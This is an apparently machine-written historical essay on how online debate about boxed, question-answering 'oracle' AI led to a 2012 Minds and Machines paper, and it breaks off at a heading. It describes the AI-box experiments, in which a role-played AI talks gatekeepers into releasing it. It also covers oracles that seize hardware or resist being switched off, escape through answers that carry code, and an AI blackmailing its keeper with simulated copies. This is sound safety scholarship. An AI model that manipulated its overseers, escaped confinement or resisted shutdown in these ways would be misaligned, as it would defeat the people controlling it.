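# How forum debate about boxed, question-answering AI became the 2012 article "Thinking Inside the Box"

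## What an oracle AI is and where it was discussed

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) start from the premise that there is no strong reason to think AI must stop at the human level, and that a machine well above that level would have great power to direct the future according to motives that might be flawed. They hold that intelligence and motives vary independently, so the machine's intelligence would not guarantee good motives. The oracle idea appeals to people who worry about such machines because an AI that only answers questions might be less dangerous than one that acts for itself.

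People had been debating online whether an AI that only answers questions would be safe for about a decade before "Thinking Inside the Box" appeared in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*. "Every now and then, someone proposes the Oracle AI strategy," the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote critically in a 2008 blog post, *Dreams of Friendliness*. Critics raised two main objections. A clever enough machine might do harm through its answers alone, by persuading people to do harmful things. And a machine that finds superhuman answers must already be pursuing some goal to find them, so "just answering" is less passive than it sounds. Armstrong and his co-authors took both objections seriously and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

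### The terms

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the oracle with two other kinds of machine, the genie and the sovereign. In a effort to fight malaria, an oracle asked which of fifty compounds is most likely to work as a drug would name one and do nothing more. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. If told to make the drug, it would run the laboratory, deliver the doses and report back. A sovereign has a standing mandate to act in the world as it sees fit. If charged with reducing disease, it might spend decades building clinics, draining swamps and lobbying governments without asking anyone.

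Boxing means confining an AI so that its only contact with the world is a restricted channel to its operators. For example, an AI is boxed if it runs on a computer in a sealed room with no network connection and one text terminal. Writers often conflate boxed AIs with oracles, and a footnote in *Thinking Inside the Box* gives "AI-in-a-box" as another common term for an oracle. But a boxed AI may be strongly motivated to escape, while an oracle might in principle run on an open network and only answer questions, because that is its only goal. The distinction between restraining an AI and shaping its goals later became the article's main way of sorting methods of control.

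A superintelligence is an AI much better than humans at achieving goals across nearly all domains. It would outdo the best people at physics, business, military planning and persuasion, for example, so a program that only beats every grandmaster at chess does not qualify. Persuasion matters most for the oracle debate because a boxed AI can still persuade people.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are designed so that it does not harm humans, even when it is far more capable than they are. A Friendly AI looking for a malaria drug would not infect villagers to speed up its trials, because doing so would conflict with its goals. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom use "Friendliness" as shorthand for whatever constraints on behaviour or motivation keep a superintelligent system from harming humans, deliberately or by accident.

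A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and the AI tries to maximize the expected value of that number. The expected value of an action is each outcome's number times its probability, added up over all outcomes. An oracle's utility function might give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If compound A is the right answer with probability 0.7 and compound B with probability 0.2, then naming A has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and naming B has an expected value of 0.2, so the oracle names A.

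The same arithmetic shows why meeting the definition of an oracle doesn't make an AI safe. That function has no term for people, so if taking over more computers would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.7 to 0.9, it ranks taking them over above leaving them alone. The wiki on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the debate, gives an extreme example in which an oracle might work out that it could answer better after turning all matter outside its box into computing hardware, which would kill everyone. The oracle its builders want is therefore a machine that *in fact* affects the world only through its answers, and most of the dispute was about how anyone could achieve that.

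### The places and the people

The oldest venue was the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991 and drew transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. Bostrom joined in 1995. Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the Swedish computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg also took part, so two of the article's three authors, Bostrom and Sandberg, had shared a mailing list with its best-known critic, Yudkowsky, since the 1990s. Members discussed the oracle proposal there, and on a later list called SL4, long before any academic publication dealt with it at length.

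SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was Yudkowsky's own mailing list, where subscribers wrote about superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. According to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the first message went out on 6 February 2000. On 27 July of that year, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, so documents from the time of the article use the older name.

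Much of the discussion then moved to blogs. Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog on rationality and the future. Timelines credits Hanson with starting it, while Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts it among his institute's outreach projects. The two accounts are compatible, since Hanson was a research associate there. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, using his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material. This is why *Dreams of Friendliness* appears on LessWrong with a date about six months before the site existed.

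The institute was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation, and which closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg recalls that in its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director. He also recalls strong pressure to produce papers that were "academically legible", partly because money was short and partly because outside faculty members sat on appointment panels. AI worried the staff from the start, but it became a core part of their academic research only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, and a study group that met to discuss the drafts also produced research papers. Sandberg does not name "Thinking Inside the Box" as one of those papers, but the timing fits, and "Thinking Inside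 the Box" cites Bostrom's book as a work in preparation.

Sandberg also writes that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community". This roughly describes how the oracle article came about, though his examples are two other ideas, both about the motives of intelligent machines. He took part in the history he describes, and he warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

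Bostrom was already interested in the problem in 1997, when he asked in *Predictions from Philosophy?* whether a superintelligence could outwit humans into serving its aims even if they had taken strict precautions against manipulation. The LessWrong wiki credits him with the name "Oracle AI". In a comment under *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky wrote that because Bostrom thought the concept might be important, he himself reconsidered it every year or so and asked how much safety it would provide. He added that "Friendly Oracle AI" would be the proper name, since its builders would still have to do all the theoretical work. The comment opens with the word "Pdf". One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky was probably addressing a user called pdf23ds, after another had taken the word as a sign that a draft of the article already existed in 2008.

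Sandberg had given a talk called "Friendly Superintelligence" at Extro 5, a transhumanist conference, in June 2001. Stuart Armstrong, the article's lead author and a mathematician by training, came to the institute later. Sandberg says FHI hired Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011, but FHI had issued a technical report by Armstrong in 2010, so he was working with the group before he was hired.

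"Thinking Inside the Box" came partly from the same circle that had argued on the lists. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Singularity Institute had always had ties. Bostrom became an adviser to the Singularity Institute in 2004. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on the same subject. Armstrong and his co-authors thank thirteen people in their acknowledgements, including Yudkowsky, Hanson, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, and Carl Shulman, who had once played the human gatekeeper in one of Yudkowsky's boxing experiments.

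### The journal

*Minds and Machines* has appeared since 1991 and covers the intersection of philosophy, computer science and cognitive science. In a February editorial, Wheeler (2011) called it a leading forum for debate on the philosophical side of those fields. On its *Aims and scope* page for Minds and Machines, the publisher lists the ethics of AI among the journal's areas and invites discussion of "important and controversial issues". An older version of this text appears on a blog, in Conscious Robots' *Journal for Artificial Intelligence, Philosophy and Cognitive Science* (2007). There the editors especially encouraged strong stands on controversial issues and said that important articles might exceed the normal length.

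A 26-page paper on how to restrain a hypothetical machine was thus unusual for the journal but not out of place. Bostrom had published there in 2006, on whether running the same mind twice doubles the amount of experience, and his paper on the motives of superintelligent machines, "The Superintelligent Will", came out in the same 2012 volume as the oracle article. But the journal did require arguments to make sense to philosophers and computer scientists who had never read a mailing list.

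### The documents in order

The history rests on a handful of texts:

- March and July 2002: the AI-box experiments, two private text conversations in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a volunteer to release him. He set out the rules in *The AI-Box Experiment* (2002).
- 30 August 2008: Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness*, his fullest attack on the oracle proposal from the Overcoming Bias years.
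- 2010: Armstrong's "Utility Indifference", FHI technical report 2010-1, on adjusting a utility function so that the AI expects the same value whether or not a chosen event happens.
- 2011: the draft "Using and controlling an Oracle AI", which circulated online before the journal published the article.
- March 2011 to February 2012: a run of LessWrong threads, with titles such as "AI that doesn't want to get out", "Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?", "Safe questions to ask an Oracle?" and "Yet another safe oracle AI proposal".
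- 24 May 2012: the date on which *Minds and Machines* accepted the article, according to Oxford's repository record for *Thinking inside the box*. It fills pages 299 to 324 of volume 22.
- 2013: Armstrong's shorter conference paper, "Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI", in a volume edited by the philosopher Vincent Müller, who had by then joined the FHI team.

The conference paper came out of a 2011 conference but was published after the article, so the publication dates don't reliably show the order of writing. The article was accepted thirteen days after Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published the critique that began the dispute over "tool AI", software that calculates and displays options without pursuing a goal of its own. That left almost no time to address the critique in the article.

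### What survives

The public debate is well preserved. An archive of the Extropians list covers 1996 to 2003 but omits the list's first five years, when the earliest exchanges about confined machines may have taken place. The LessWrong threads are still online with their comments and time stamps. The Oxford repository lists the article with the older word order in its title, "using and controlling", and an abstract that differs in a few phrases from the printed one.

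Most of the private discussion is lost or was never public. Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box experiments forbade both players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agreed, so the arguments that produced the known results remain private. He called the tests "strictly anecdotal evidence". No reviewer's report on the 2012 article has come to light, nor has any correspondence between its authors and the journal's editor. The effects of peer review can therefore only be inferred from differences between versions, which may have other causes. A paragraph missing from the printed article may have been cut because a reviewer objected, because one of the thirteen people in the acknowledgements did, or because the authors changed their minds.

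## 2001–2008: arguments over boxed AI on mailing lists and Overcoming Bias

In the early 2000s, people on the mailing lists repeatedly proposed quarantining a new AI in a box until it had convinced its programmers that it was safe. Yudkowsky thought this was no protection, because an AI much smarter than its keepers could talk them into releasing it. His opponents answered that they could always say no. He wrote the exchange up as a dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message he sent to the Extropians list on 6 July. The dialogue ends with one speaker challenging the other to a bet.

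### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky had already run the bet twice. He played the AI, and a volunteer gatekeeper decided whether to let it out. In March 2002 he offered Nathan Russell $10 for keeping him in, and Russell released him. David McFadzean, a better-known figure in the community, knew of that result but still could not imagine what would persuade him to let the AI out. In July he played for $20 and also released Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2002) told the list in the thread that followed, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, that the second conversation took about four hours. McFadzean had chosen to continue past the agreed minimum of two hours.

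The players had agreed beforehand only on the minimum time and the secrecy. After the second run Yudkowsky wrote full rules for anyone who wanted to repeat the test, and said he had followed the AI player's rules in both runs. Under these rules the AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let it go. Tricking him into typing "You are out" does not count, and neither does getting him to accept the blueprint for a nanotechnology factory, although a real AI could obviously use one to escape. The AI player may use any argument, honest or dishonest, but may not make offers or threats outside the game, such as offering a payment of $100 afterwards.

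The gatekeeper must stay and talk for the agreed time, but he may resist however he likes, including by ignoring logic or dropping out of character. He may not consult friends or make the AI face an imaginary committee. He also may not stall by demanding something the AI player cannot produce. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player provides one and it counts as real in the game. The AI player also reports the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on the cure or on the AI's code. If the two players disagree about the rules, the gatekeeper decides.

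Some of these rules help the gatekeeper, since a real AI would be willing to trick its way out. Others help the AI, since a real gatekeeper could leave the room, phone a colleague or have someone else test the cure. The experiment therefore tests only whether a person who has resolved to say no will keep saying it to someone over a text terminal.

Yudkowsky described the aim in much the same way on 7 July, in reply to a subscriber, Michael Wiik, who had called the protocol ridiculous. He said people kept telling him that they couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say to change their minds, and the point was to show they were wrong. Wiik had also asked what would stop the AI player from lying about whether he accepted the protocol. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper, not the AI player, has to announce the release to the list, so the AI player cannot win by cheating without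 the gatekeeper's consent.

Yudkowsky drew a broader conclusion in his answer to Colin Hales, who doubted that an AI clever enough to argue its way out would ever be in a box. Yudkowsky wrote that people would still propose bigger boxes, such as a whole sealed laboratory, but that all such designs are "moot" if one can clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep the AI in. The two runs fell well short of demonstrating that, because each tested a single gatekeeper with sole power to open the box, and a laboratory could require several people to agree. Yudkowsky's page lists committees of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try.

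Hal Finney, another subscriber, was impressed by the results and said he would never have believed them possible. But he wondered how committed the two gatekeepers had been. They had said they were firm, but he wanted to know what they imagined would happen if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. Finney suggested that future gatekeepers answer such questions in public beforehand, so that readers could judge how firm they were. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page.

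The secrecy drew the most lasting criticism. When a subscriber asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused because he thought readers would look at the arguments and decide they would have resisted them. If readers didn't know what had happened, he thought, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. Ron Garret, commenting later on LessWrong, objected that secret experimental protocols are "anathema to science". One failed gatekeeper's reasons would tell readers little about what might work on them, but without a transcript they have to take the players' word that the rules were followed.

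Yudkowsky later played three more games. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), a post on Overcoming Bias, he explained that he had previously accepted only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine losing. Then people who seemed merely curious began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let the AI out. The money tempted him, and he played after checking that they could afford to lose it. He won the first of these games and lost the next two, which brought his total to three wins in five. He then stopped because he disliked "the person I turned into" when he started to lose.

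### What five role-plays can show

The experiments are strongest as evidence against the claim that nobody who had firmly decided to refuse could be persuaded to release the AI. A single release is enough to refute it, provided the gatekeeper was sincere and the players followed the rules. Yudkowsky said that the test differed from ordinary role-playing because it was not meant as a fair game. If the AI player had turned out to have no chance, that would have been a legitimate answer. The AI player did have a chance, and a superintelligence would presumably have a better one.

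The five results provide almost no information about how often people would let the AI out. If they were independent trials on gatekeepers drawn at random from some population, a standard 95% confidence interval for the release rate would run from about 15% to about 95%. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the gatekeepers were volunteers from a small community and the same man played the AI every time.

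The games are also weak evidence that gatekeepers hold out better when more money is at stake. Yudkowsky won both games played for small sums and one of the three played for large ones. If the stakes made no difference and three of the five gatekeepers were going to give in anyway, the chance that both small-stakes gatekeepers would be among those three is 3/5 × 2/4, or 30%. And the later volunteers had different reasons for playing, so a real effect of money would be hard to separate from an effect of who volunteered.

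Finney's doubt about motivation applies to all five experiments. Every gatekeeper knew that there was no AI and that nothing he typed would affect the world. Someone guarding a real machine would have far more to fear from releasing it, but he might also have far more to gain if it could cure cancer, so it isn't clear which way the artificial setting biased the results. The experiments also don't address the more modest case for boxing, in which a box is one safeguard among several and may hold a machine only somewhat smarter than its keepers.

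### Two meanings of "oracle"

The quarantine proposal was to keep an AI confined until its makers trusted it. A separate idea, using the confined AI to answer questions either in the meantime or permanently, acquired the name "oracle". Pablo's entry *Oracle AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki describes this idea as "apparently first suggested by Nick Bostrom". Primary evidence comes from *Re: Passive AI*, an email that Bostrom sent to SL4 on 11 December 2005. He was replying to Michael Wilson, who had compared somebody else's proposal to "Nick Bostrom's" option of building an oracle. Wilson used the word as one that subscribers would recognise, so it must be older than the exchange. Bostrom did not dispute the credit, but he objected to Wilson calling an oracle his preferred option and said he had no settled opinion.

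Bostrom thought an oracle might have an advantage because its goal seemed easier to specify than that of the AI Yudkowsky planned, which would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then remake the world accordingly. An oracle would only have to answer questions under a few simple constraints. In Bostrom's example, it would find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using only specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. If the builders could also rule out crude disasters, such as the AI converting the universe into computing hardware, they could ask it for cancer drugs and, before building a more ambitious AI, ask what would happen if they did.

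Wilson had studied how to build an oracle and thought it much easier than any of Yudkowsky's proposals for Friendly AI, though still very hard. But he considered an oracle tremendously dangerous to have around. Anyone who carries out its plan lets it reshape the world through him, with no guarantee that it understood what he wanted. Wilson called the idea of a public oracle hopelessly naive, since some fool would soon ask it how to build an AI to serve his own ends. He thought an oracle would probably reduce the risk if it were in the hands of careful researchers working in secret.

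Bostrom agreed that the right to ask questions would have to be limited. But he argued that whoever built the first powerful AI would have to be trusted with it, whatever its design, so the problem was not specific to oracles. A reckless person might ask an oracle dangerous questions, but without an oracle he would presumably build a dangerous AI directly. It might also be easier to persuade such people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a Friendly AI.

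In this exchange, an oracle is an AI whose own goal is to answer questions. Other people used the word for a captive, an AI that has some other, possibly hostile goal and is kept in a box to answer its keepers' questions. The difference matters for nearly every argument about safety. If the keepers ask for a malaria drug, a captive that wants to fill the world with copies of itself will name a good compound only while their trust is useful to it, and will look for a chance to get out. An AI that wants only to answer correctly has no separate plan to hide, though it might still take over computers to answer better.

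The two meanings of "oracle" were still causing confusion in 2012, when Karnofsky described oracles mainly as hostile AIs in boxes and proposed the "tool" as an alternative. One LessWrong reader replied that "oracle" had always meant an AI with the goal of answering questions, citing an SL4 email that Yudkowsky wrote to Tim Freeman in 2007. That reply overstated the case, because people had often conflated the two ideas. Armstrong's conference paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, defines an oracle as an AI that does not act but only answers questions, which fits both meanings.

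The AI-box experiments concern an AI held in confinement. When Yudkowsky returned to the subject on Overcoming Bias in August 2008, he wrote mostly about an AI whose only goal is to answer questions.

### Whether answering questions takes a goal

*Dreams of Friendliness* continues a post from the day before, in which Yudkowsky attacked plans for safe AI that rest on everyday reasoning about cause and effect. His example was an AI rewarded for human smiles in the hope that it will make people happy. A powerful AI might find other ways to produce smiles, including surgery. He saw the oracle as the same kind of plan, and mentioned in passing that an AI built to answer questions might similarly fail by filling the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy ones. But his main argument concerns what any machine must be like to answer hard questions at all.

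Yudkowsky wrote that people who reinvent the oracle usually begin by saying that it wouldn't need goals, because it would just answer questions. He replied that good answers are extremely rare among possible answers. For example, a chain of 100 amino acids, each one of 20 common kinds, can take about 10^130 different forms. If a machine names one that blocks a malaria parasite, some process must have steered it to one of the very few chains that work. Yudkowsky calls such steering optimisation. He argued that a superintelligent oracle would need a great deal of it to choose what to learn, make sense of its data and improve its own code. The goal of answering questions would therefore lead to subgoals such as getting more information and becoming more intelligent.

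He thought people overlook this because they imagine the machine as being like themselves. Someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" doesn't feel that he is pursuing a goal. But he wanted to answer, knew how to turn his head, and had bought a carefully designed watch. Because all of this stays in the background, answering seems to take no effort.

The last step in the argument is that strong optimisation tends to have side effects nobody chose. Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection favoured only the copying of genes, yet it produced humans, who have since altered much of the Earth's land for their own purposes. A machine that optimises much harder than people do, without sharing their values, would be frightening even if its only goal were to answer questions.

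The first step of the argument holds, because good answers to hard questions don't turn up by luck and something has to select them. But the machine need not have the kind of goal that produces subgoals about the outside world. A commenter who joined the thread some years later gave the example of a toaster, which makes toast because it can do nothing else. Nobody had to take a general-purpose problem solver and restrict it to toast. The commenter said the same of Google's search engine, which is complex and useful but does nothing until someone types a query. Whether a machine has goals depends on how it works inside, which an observer can't determine from good answers alone.

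Elsewhere in the thread, commenters discussed an oracle that does have a goal. Tim Tyler argued that an oracle is a slow way to use AI, because people have to carry out its advice. He said its owners might soon face an army of robots built by somebody less cautious, and their own AI would be "screaming to be let out of its box" as the only way to prevent defeat. Someone objected that an oracle wouldn't care about the robots. The reply was that this depends on its utility function. If the oracle scores a point for every correct prediction, an invader who switches it off ends its scoring, so it might want to prevent that at all costs. An oracle could have this motive without malice or a desire for freedom, because its score depends on future events.

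### A predictor that only predicts

A commenter named Shane challenged Yudkowsky most persistently. He described a safe oracle that would compile data into one enormous probability distribution, in effect a table of how likely every event is given every other. Users could look up, for example, the chance of a drought next summer if the winter is dry. The oracle would not try to get information or form subgoals. Shane thought that with enough data and a big enough computer it could still be very useful to people making decisions, and that the danger lay in what they did with it. They might notice, for example, that its predictions would improve if they let it collect its own data, and before long it would no longer be passive.

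A second commenter made a similar proposal for software that would find relationships in large amounts of data and leave the thinking and any improvements to people. He called it "a tool", the word Karnofsky would use four years later, and said it differed from Google only in having better algorithms.

Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't call such a machine impossible, but he wrote that he was "extremely doubtful" of any passively safe superintelligence. He reasoned that to predict a complicated world, it would need to work out programs that describe parts of that world and then run them. If a user asked what a typical hostile AI would do, computing the probability distribution might involve running a hostile AI. The human programmers might have made mistakes in the walls around that simulation, and the simulated AI might also leave something in the results to tempt or manipulate the person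 reading them.

Another commenter, Vladimir, argued that Shane had only renamed the problem, because building an accurate model is a goal like any other and would give the machine the usual reason to acquire more computing power. Shane asked why it would, since someone puts data in, the algorithm updates the distribution, and the program halts. He compared it to gzip, a common file-compression program, which nobody expects to seize other computers, however large the machine it runs on. The comparison is apt because good compression and good prediction are equivalent. A program that can predict what comes next in a file can store the file in less space.

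Vladimir admitted that he lacked important parts of the answer. His best guess was that a system becomes dangerous when its model of the world includes its own hardware, so that it treats the computer it runs on and everything outside as parts of one computation. Rearranging things outside might then be a more efficient way to finish the job. Shane found this plausible, and wrote that it would be really bad news if the line between such a system and a harmless one was very thin.

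Yudkowsky then changed the example to a compressor that improves itself by searching through arbitrary programs for the one that best predicts its data. That program might predict well because it contains a self-improving AI, or because it has broken into unguarded machines through the internet connection. Shane agreed that running arbitrary code could be a problem, but he had something simpler in mind, like context tree weighting. This is a fixed method that predicts the next symbol in a sequence by averaging over many simple models, each looking back a different distance.

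Yudkowsky asked whether that machine could work out Newton's laws. If not, he said, it fell well short of what he meant by an oracle, and he wondered what important role it could play. Shane guessed that the simplest version could not, though a version with better pattern-fitting might reproduce the effect of the laws in its predictions. He suggested using the machine in financial markets. Jim Simons had made $3 billion the year before from a company that looked for statistical patterns in prices, and Shane thought a far larger machine could probably do better.

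Shane had the stronger argument on the original premise. A fixed calculation that halts when it is done has no goal that gathering resources would serve, so a machine can give useful answers without having dangerous subgoals. Yudkowsky in effect gave up the claim that every answering machine has them, and argued instead that a predictor strong enough to matter would have to search through programs it had not been given and might find a dangerous one. That risk depends on how the search works. One commenter said he could have a theorem prover look for compression programs with provably high efficiency and would never expect it to produce an AI that takes over the internet. Nobody in the thread showed how far a predictor could improve before Yudkowsky's worry applied to it.

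### A machine with no effect on the world

If the oracle does have a goal, its builders might try to make that goal harmless. Yudkowsky said he had heard someone propose giving the AI infinite negative utility if it affects the world in any way except by talking to its programmers through the proper channel.

No physical machine can meet that condition. Current flows through its transistors and its hard drive spins, and moving matter exerts a gravitational pull on everything nearby. Yudkowsky estimated that a spinning drive might shift things outside the room by the width of a few neutrons. That sounds negligible, but many physical systems are chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow. The weather a few months later might depend on it. (One reader added that programmers used to make the much bigger drives of an earlier era creep across the floor, and even raced them.)

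Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a forbidden effect is worth minus infinity. If an answer has any probability p, however small, of causing such an effect, its expected value is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−∞), which is minus infinity. Every other answer has the same expected value, and so does staying silent. The AI therefore has no basis for choosing among them, and its builders cannot predict what it will do.

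This part of the argument is correct, and making the penalty finite doesn't fix the proposal. If the AI loses 1,000 points for having any effect, and every option has some effect, then every option loses 1,000 points and their ranking doesn't change. The builders need a penalty that grows with the size of the effect. That requires a measure of size that excludes changes the width of a neutron but includes a factory, and that doesn't penalize the AI when a good answer leads to a malaria drug and changes millions of lives.

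Yudkowsky argued that people divide the world into objects and noticeable events, and imagine "effects" as separate things that a machine could switch off. A superintelligence might divide the world quite differently. An instruction to do nothing except answer the programmers' questions as they meant them uses categories that are not part of physics, so somebody has to define them. Yudkowsky called defining them "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem", though he did not say that an oracle was impossible.

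The infinite penalty was an easy target, and he himself called it a silly suggestion. Bostrom's 2005 version is harder to dismiss because it restricts the means the AI may use (the circuits, the sources and the five seconds) rather than requiring the AI to have no effects. Gravity from a hard drive breaks none of those limits. The builders would still have to define "using only those circuits" so that a very clever optimiser could not satisfy the definition in some unintended way. Bostrom acknowledged this by making safe rules an "if". The argument therefore shows that the definition is hard to write, but not that it is as hard as defining everything people value.

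Rules about side effects don't cover the oracle's answers, because the answers are the intended effect. A commenter imagined a farmer asking how to harvest grain more efficiently. The oracle tells him to build a robot and, thirty seconds later, supplies the design and the software. Once he runs the software, the AI is effectively out of its box. The builders could forbid questions whose answers involve code, but the commenter noted that the oracle could then discuss less and less of the world as computers spread. Others asked what the owners should do if the honest answer to "How do I do this most efficiently?" is "Put me in charge of it."

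### Asking an oracle for a good AI

Yudkowsky's remaining argument was that an oracle would not be a shortcut. Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would take a machine with general human-level intelligence. By analogy, he called an oracle "FAI-complete" (FAI stands for Friendly AI) if a user can ask it in plain English how to program an AI that always does the right thing and get a correct reply. A correct reply requires an understanding of what people mean by "the right thing", which is the hardest part of building a Friendly AI. He suspected that this difficulty is always hidden in the second step of clever schemes for getting the answer out of a machine. The oracle would also have to rewrite its own code perhaps a billion times and still only answer questions at the end. Keeping a goal intact through so many changes is another problem that the builders of a Friendly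 AI would have to solve.

The argument is persuasive for that question. The builders need the oracle to answer what they meant, and if they can specify what they mean by "right" well enough for that, they could have given an acting machine the same goal. But a machine might predict very accurately which designs people would approve of after long reflection without aiming to bring those designs about. Its builders would then need it to report its predictions honestly, which may be easier than giving it good values. The argument also has little bearing on an oracle that people use only to choose among fifty drug compounds or to check whether a program meets a written specification.

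Yudkowsky doubted that people could use even such limited answers safely. A Friendly AI would foresee the consequences of its acts and avoid the ones people would hate. He asked whether an oracle would warn its users that the answer they had asked for would destroy something they valued. One of the first replies gave the example of someone who asks how to take over the world and receives an answer that works.

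The commenter with the toaster later defended the oracle by comparing two rooms, one where an AI solves scientific problems on slips of paper and one where a team of scientists solves the same problems in a laboratory. If both rooms give the same answers, he said, they are equally dangerous, and the people who use the results are responsible in both cases. His opponent replied that the answers would differ. Scientists want to live, so they would probably mention that a new protein might kill everyone, while an AI whose only goal is to meet the request has no reason to mention it. The objection is a good one, though it doesn't require the AI to deceive anybody. A user who knows that the oracle leaves out such warnings can ask about them, but he still has to think of the right question.

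Peter, another reader, complained that Yudkowsky had not tried to evaluate the best possible version of an oracle. He asked whether Yudkowsky had requested a full description from Bostrom of what Bostrom imagined, whether the machine would take questions in English or in a language as exact as computer code, and whether its owners would limit what people could ask. Peter could imagine designs ranging from an ordinary program for checking software to the superintelligence in the post, each of which reduced some risks and increased others.

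Yudkowsky answered that the best version of a question-answering AI was one whose builders had skipped none of the hard problems. They would have made its self-improvement reliable and taught it what "should" means, and it would check the distant effects of its answers and could refuse to give them. The open question was whether people who could do all that would gain much safety by limiting the machine to answering questions. Yudkowsky reconsidered this every year or so because of Bostrom, whom he described as one of the few people in his field with whom he did not disagree lightly. Another reader had asked whether the restriction might be like two extra bits of safety on top of the fifty that the theory provides. If each bit halves the risk, two more would cut the remaining risk to a quarter.

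One commenter thought a Friendly oracle would be worth building only to review the plans for an AI that acts. He reasoned that a mistake that would be catastrophic in the acting AI might do little harm in the oracle, which could then point it out. This works if the oracle can still recognise the mistake and is willing to report it. That might not hold for a mistake about what people value, because the oracle would judge the plans by the same wrong idea.

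## 2010: utility indifference and other early material from Oxford

Asking a Friendly oracle to review the plans for an AI that acts means relying on one machine to check another. Stuart Armstrong had already proposed a longer chain of such checks. In *Chaining God*, a message to the SL4 list on 11 March 2008, he announced a paper on how people could guide an AI far beyond their understanding. They couldn't tell whether such an AI was trustworthy, but they might be able to judge one only slightly smarter than themselves. That AI would check a slightly smarter one, and so on up to the AI they wanted to guide.

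The top machine, which Armstrong called the GodAI, would work out the likely consequences of different moral systems, and people would decide which consequences they could accept. He thought people were clueless at predicting the results of such choices but skilled at judging them. In this part of the scheme the GodAI would mostly answer questions, but the aim was to settle the morality it would later act on. While working at the company InhibOx, Armstrong also gave an Oxford seminar on an incremental approach, apparently the same one, that would reduce Friendliness to the "somewhat easier problem of trust".

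The chain would be slow to build. According to LessWrong's *AGI chaining*, each machine may improve on the last only as far as its creator can still understand it, and Armstrong did not expect this approach to come anywhere near the best possible future. Under another of his rules, given in the Alignment Forum's *AGI Chaining*, the chain gathers diagnostic information and starts from scratch if anyone claims that a link is untrustworthy. The scheme also depends on every link. If each of ten machines judges the next correctly with probability 0.95, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

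### A threat from inside the box

In February 2010 Armstrong posted a puzzle on LessWrong called "The AI in a box boxes you". In it, a man named Dave has been talking to a boxed AI through a text terminal and is about to leave. The AI threatens to create several million conscious copies of him inside itself, each in exactly the situation he was in five minutes earlier. If a copy refuses to release the AI, it will torture that copy for a thousand subjective years. The AI then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

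If three million copies have exactly the same experiences as Dave, and he gives equal weight to being the original or any one of the copies, his chance of being the original is one in 3,000,001. One reader cited "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief", in which the philosopher Adam Elga defends this equal weighting. In Elga's example, a villain learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that the villain himself should surrender.

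Some readers looked for proof that Dave must be the original. One argued that the AI had promised to make the copies only after a refusal, so none could exist yet. But a copy made later would read the same words on its screen and draw the same conclusion. Another pointed out that a copy can't open the box, and argued that Dave's choice therefore matters only if he is outside. But a copy's choice still decides whether the AI tortures it. Several people thought the AI would be bluffing, since it would gain nothing by torturing copies after a refusal. Armstrong's variant of the puzzle, in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy, rules out a bluff.

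Yudkowsky answered that he always pressed the reset button in such situations, so he would never find himself in one. An AI that knew him well enough to simulate him, he wrote, would know that the threat was pointless. Someone replied that an AI could commit first to carrying out its threats, regardless of its victims' policies, and that whoever made a commitment known first would have the advantage. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that one should ignore blackmail and accept trades that benefit both sides, but wrote that he was not sure how to derive that rule.

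The threat also requires the AI to know Dave in great detail, and many readers doubted that it could reconstruct a mind from typed conversation. If it could, it wouldn't need threats because, as one commenter pointed out, it could try arguments on millions of simulated Daves until one worked. This point is more useful for designing a box, because it is a reason to limit both the AI's computing power and what it can learn about its keepers.

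### Indifference to a single event

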